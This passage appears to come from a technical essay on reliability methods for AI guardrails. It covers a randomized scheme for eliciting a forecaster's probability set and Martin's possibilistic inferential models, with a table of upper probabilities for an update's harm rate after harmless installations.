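Their solution is to involve the person who will use the forecast. This user first announces the odds of choosing each way of weighting the set's extreme members. After receiving the forecast, the user draws a weighting at random with those odds, acts on it, and gives the forecaster a share of the result. Since any weighting may come up, the forecaster does best by reporting the whole set. If the forecaster knew the weighting in advance, they could report only the single probability it produces.

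This scheme would be awkward for a guardrail because the proof needs each probability to have its own best action, and a guardrail that only allows or refuses has two actions. The random weightings would also sometimes make the guardrail act on something close to the best case, which defeats the purpose of a worst-case rule. Developers could use the scheme on simulated actions with finer choices, such as how many stations should get an update, but the paper leaves applications to machine learning for future work. Even then, the scheme would reveal only what the forecaster believes, and an honestly reported set may still exclude the true probability.

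### Reliability without a prior

Martin's possibilistic inferential models are a middle option between a full posterior and a bare bound. In the simplest one-sided version, the plausibility of a harm rate is the probability of getting a record at least as clean as the one observed, if that were the true rate. The upper probability of a claim is the highest plausibility of any rate that would make the claim true.

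Before any trials, the claim that the update's harm rate is at least 0.045 has an upper probability of 1. After n harmless installations, its upper probability is 0.955ⁿ.

| Harmless installations | Upper probability that the rate is at least 0.045 | Posterior probability if every rate was equally probable at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.955 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 66 | 0.048 | 0.046 |

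The figures in the two columns are close after the first few installations, but their justifications differ. The posterior depends on a prior that the engineers chose for convenience, whereas the upper probability comes with Martin's guarantee that a true claim gets an upper probability of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of test campaigns. Engineers can confirm this by simulating campaigns, without waiting for real harms. This guarantee answers doubts about the weights better than the plausible set does, because it needs neither a prior weight for the truth nor a value of α that depends on one.

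The method still needs a set, which here is the list of possible rates plus the assumption that every installation has the same rate and is independent of the others. That assumption is much easier to state and criticize than a list of hypotheses about the whole utility, but it can fail in the ways that make any count of harmless tests misleading. The upper probability also applies to a claim about the rate, so it doesn't directly bound the chance of harm from the next installation. If the engineers treat 0.048 as their degree of doubt, the worst-case formula from conservative Bayesian inference gives about 0.09 for the next installation, so the guardrail would refuse an update that seemed acceptable at 0.048.
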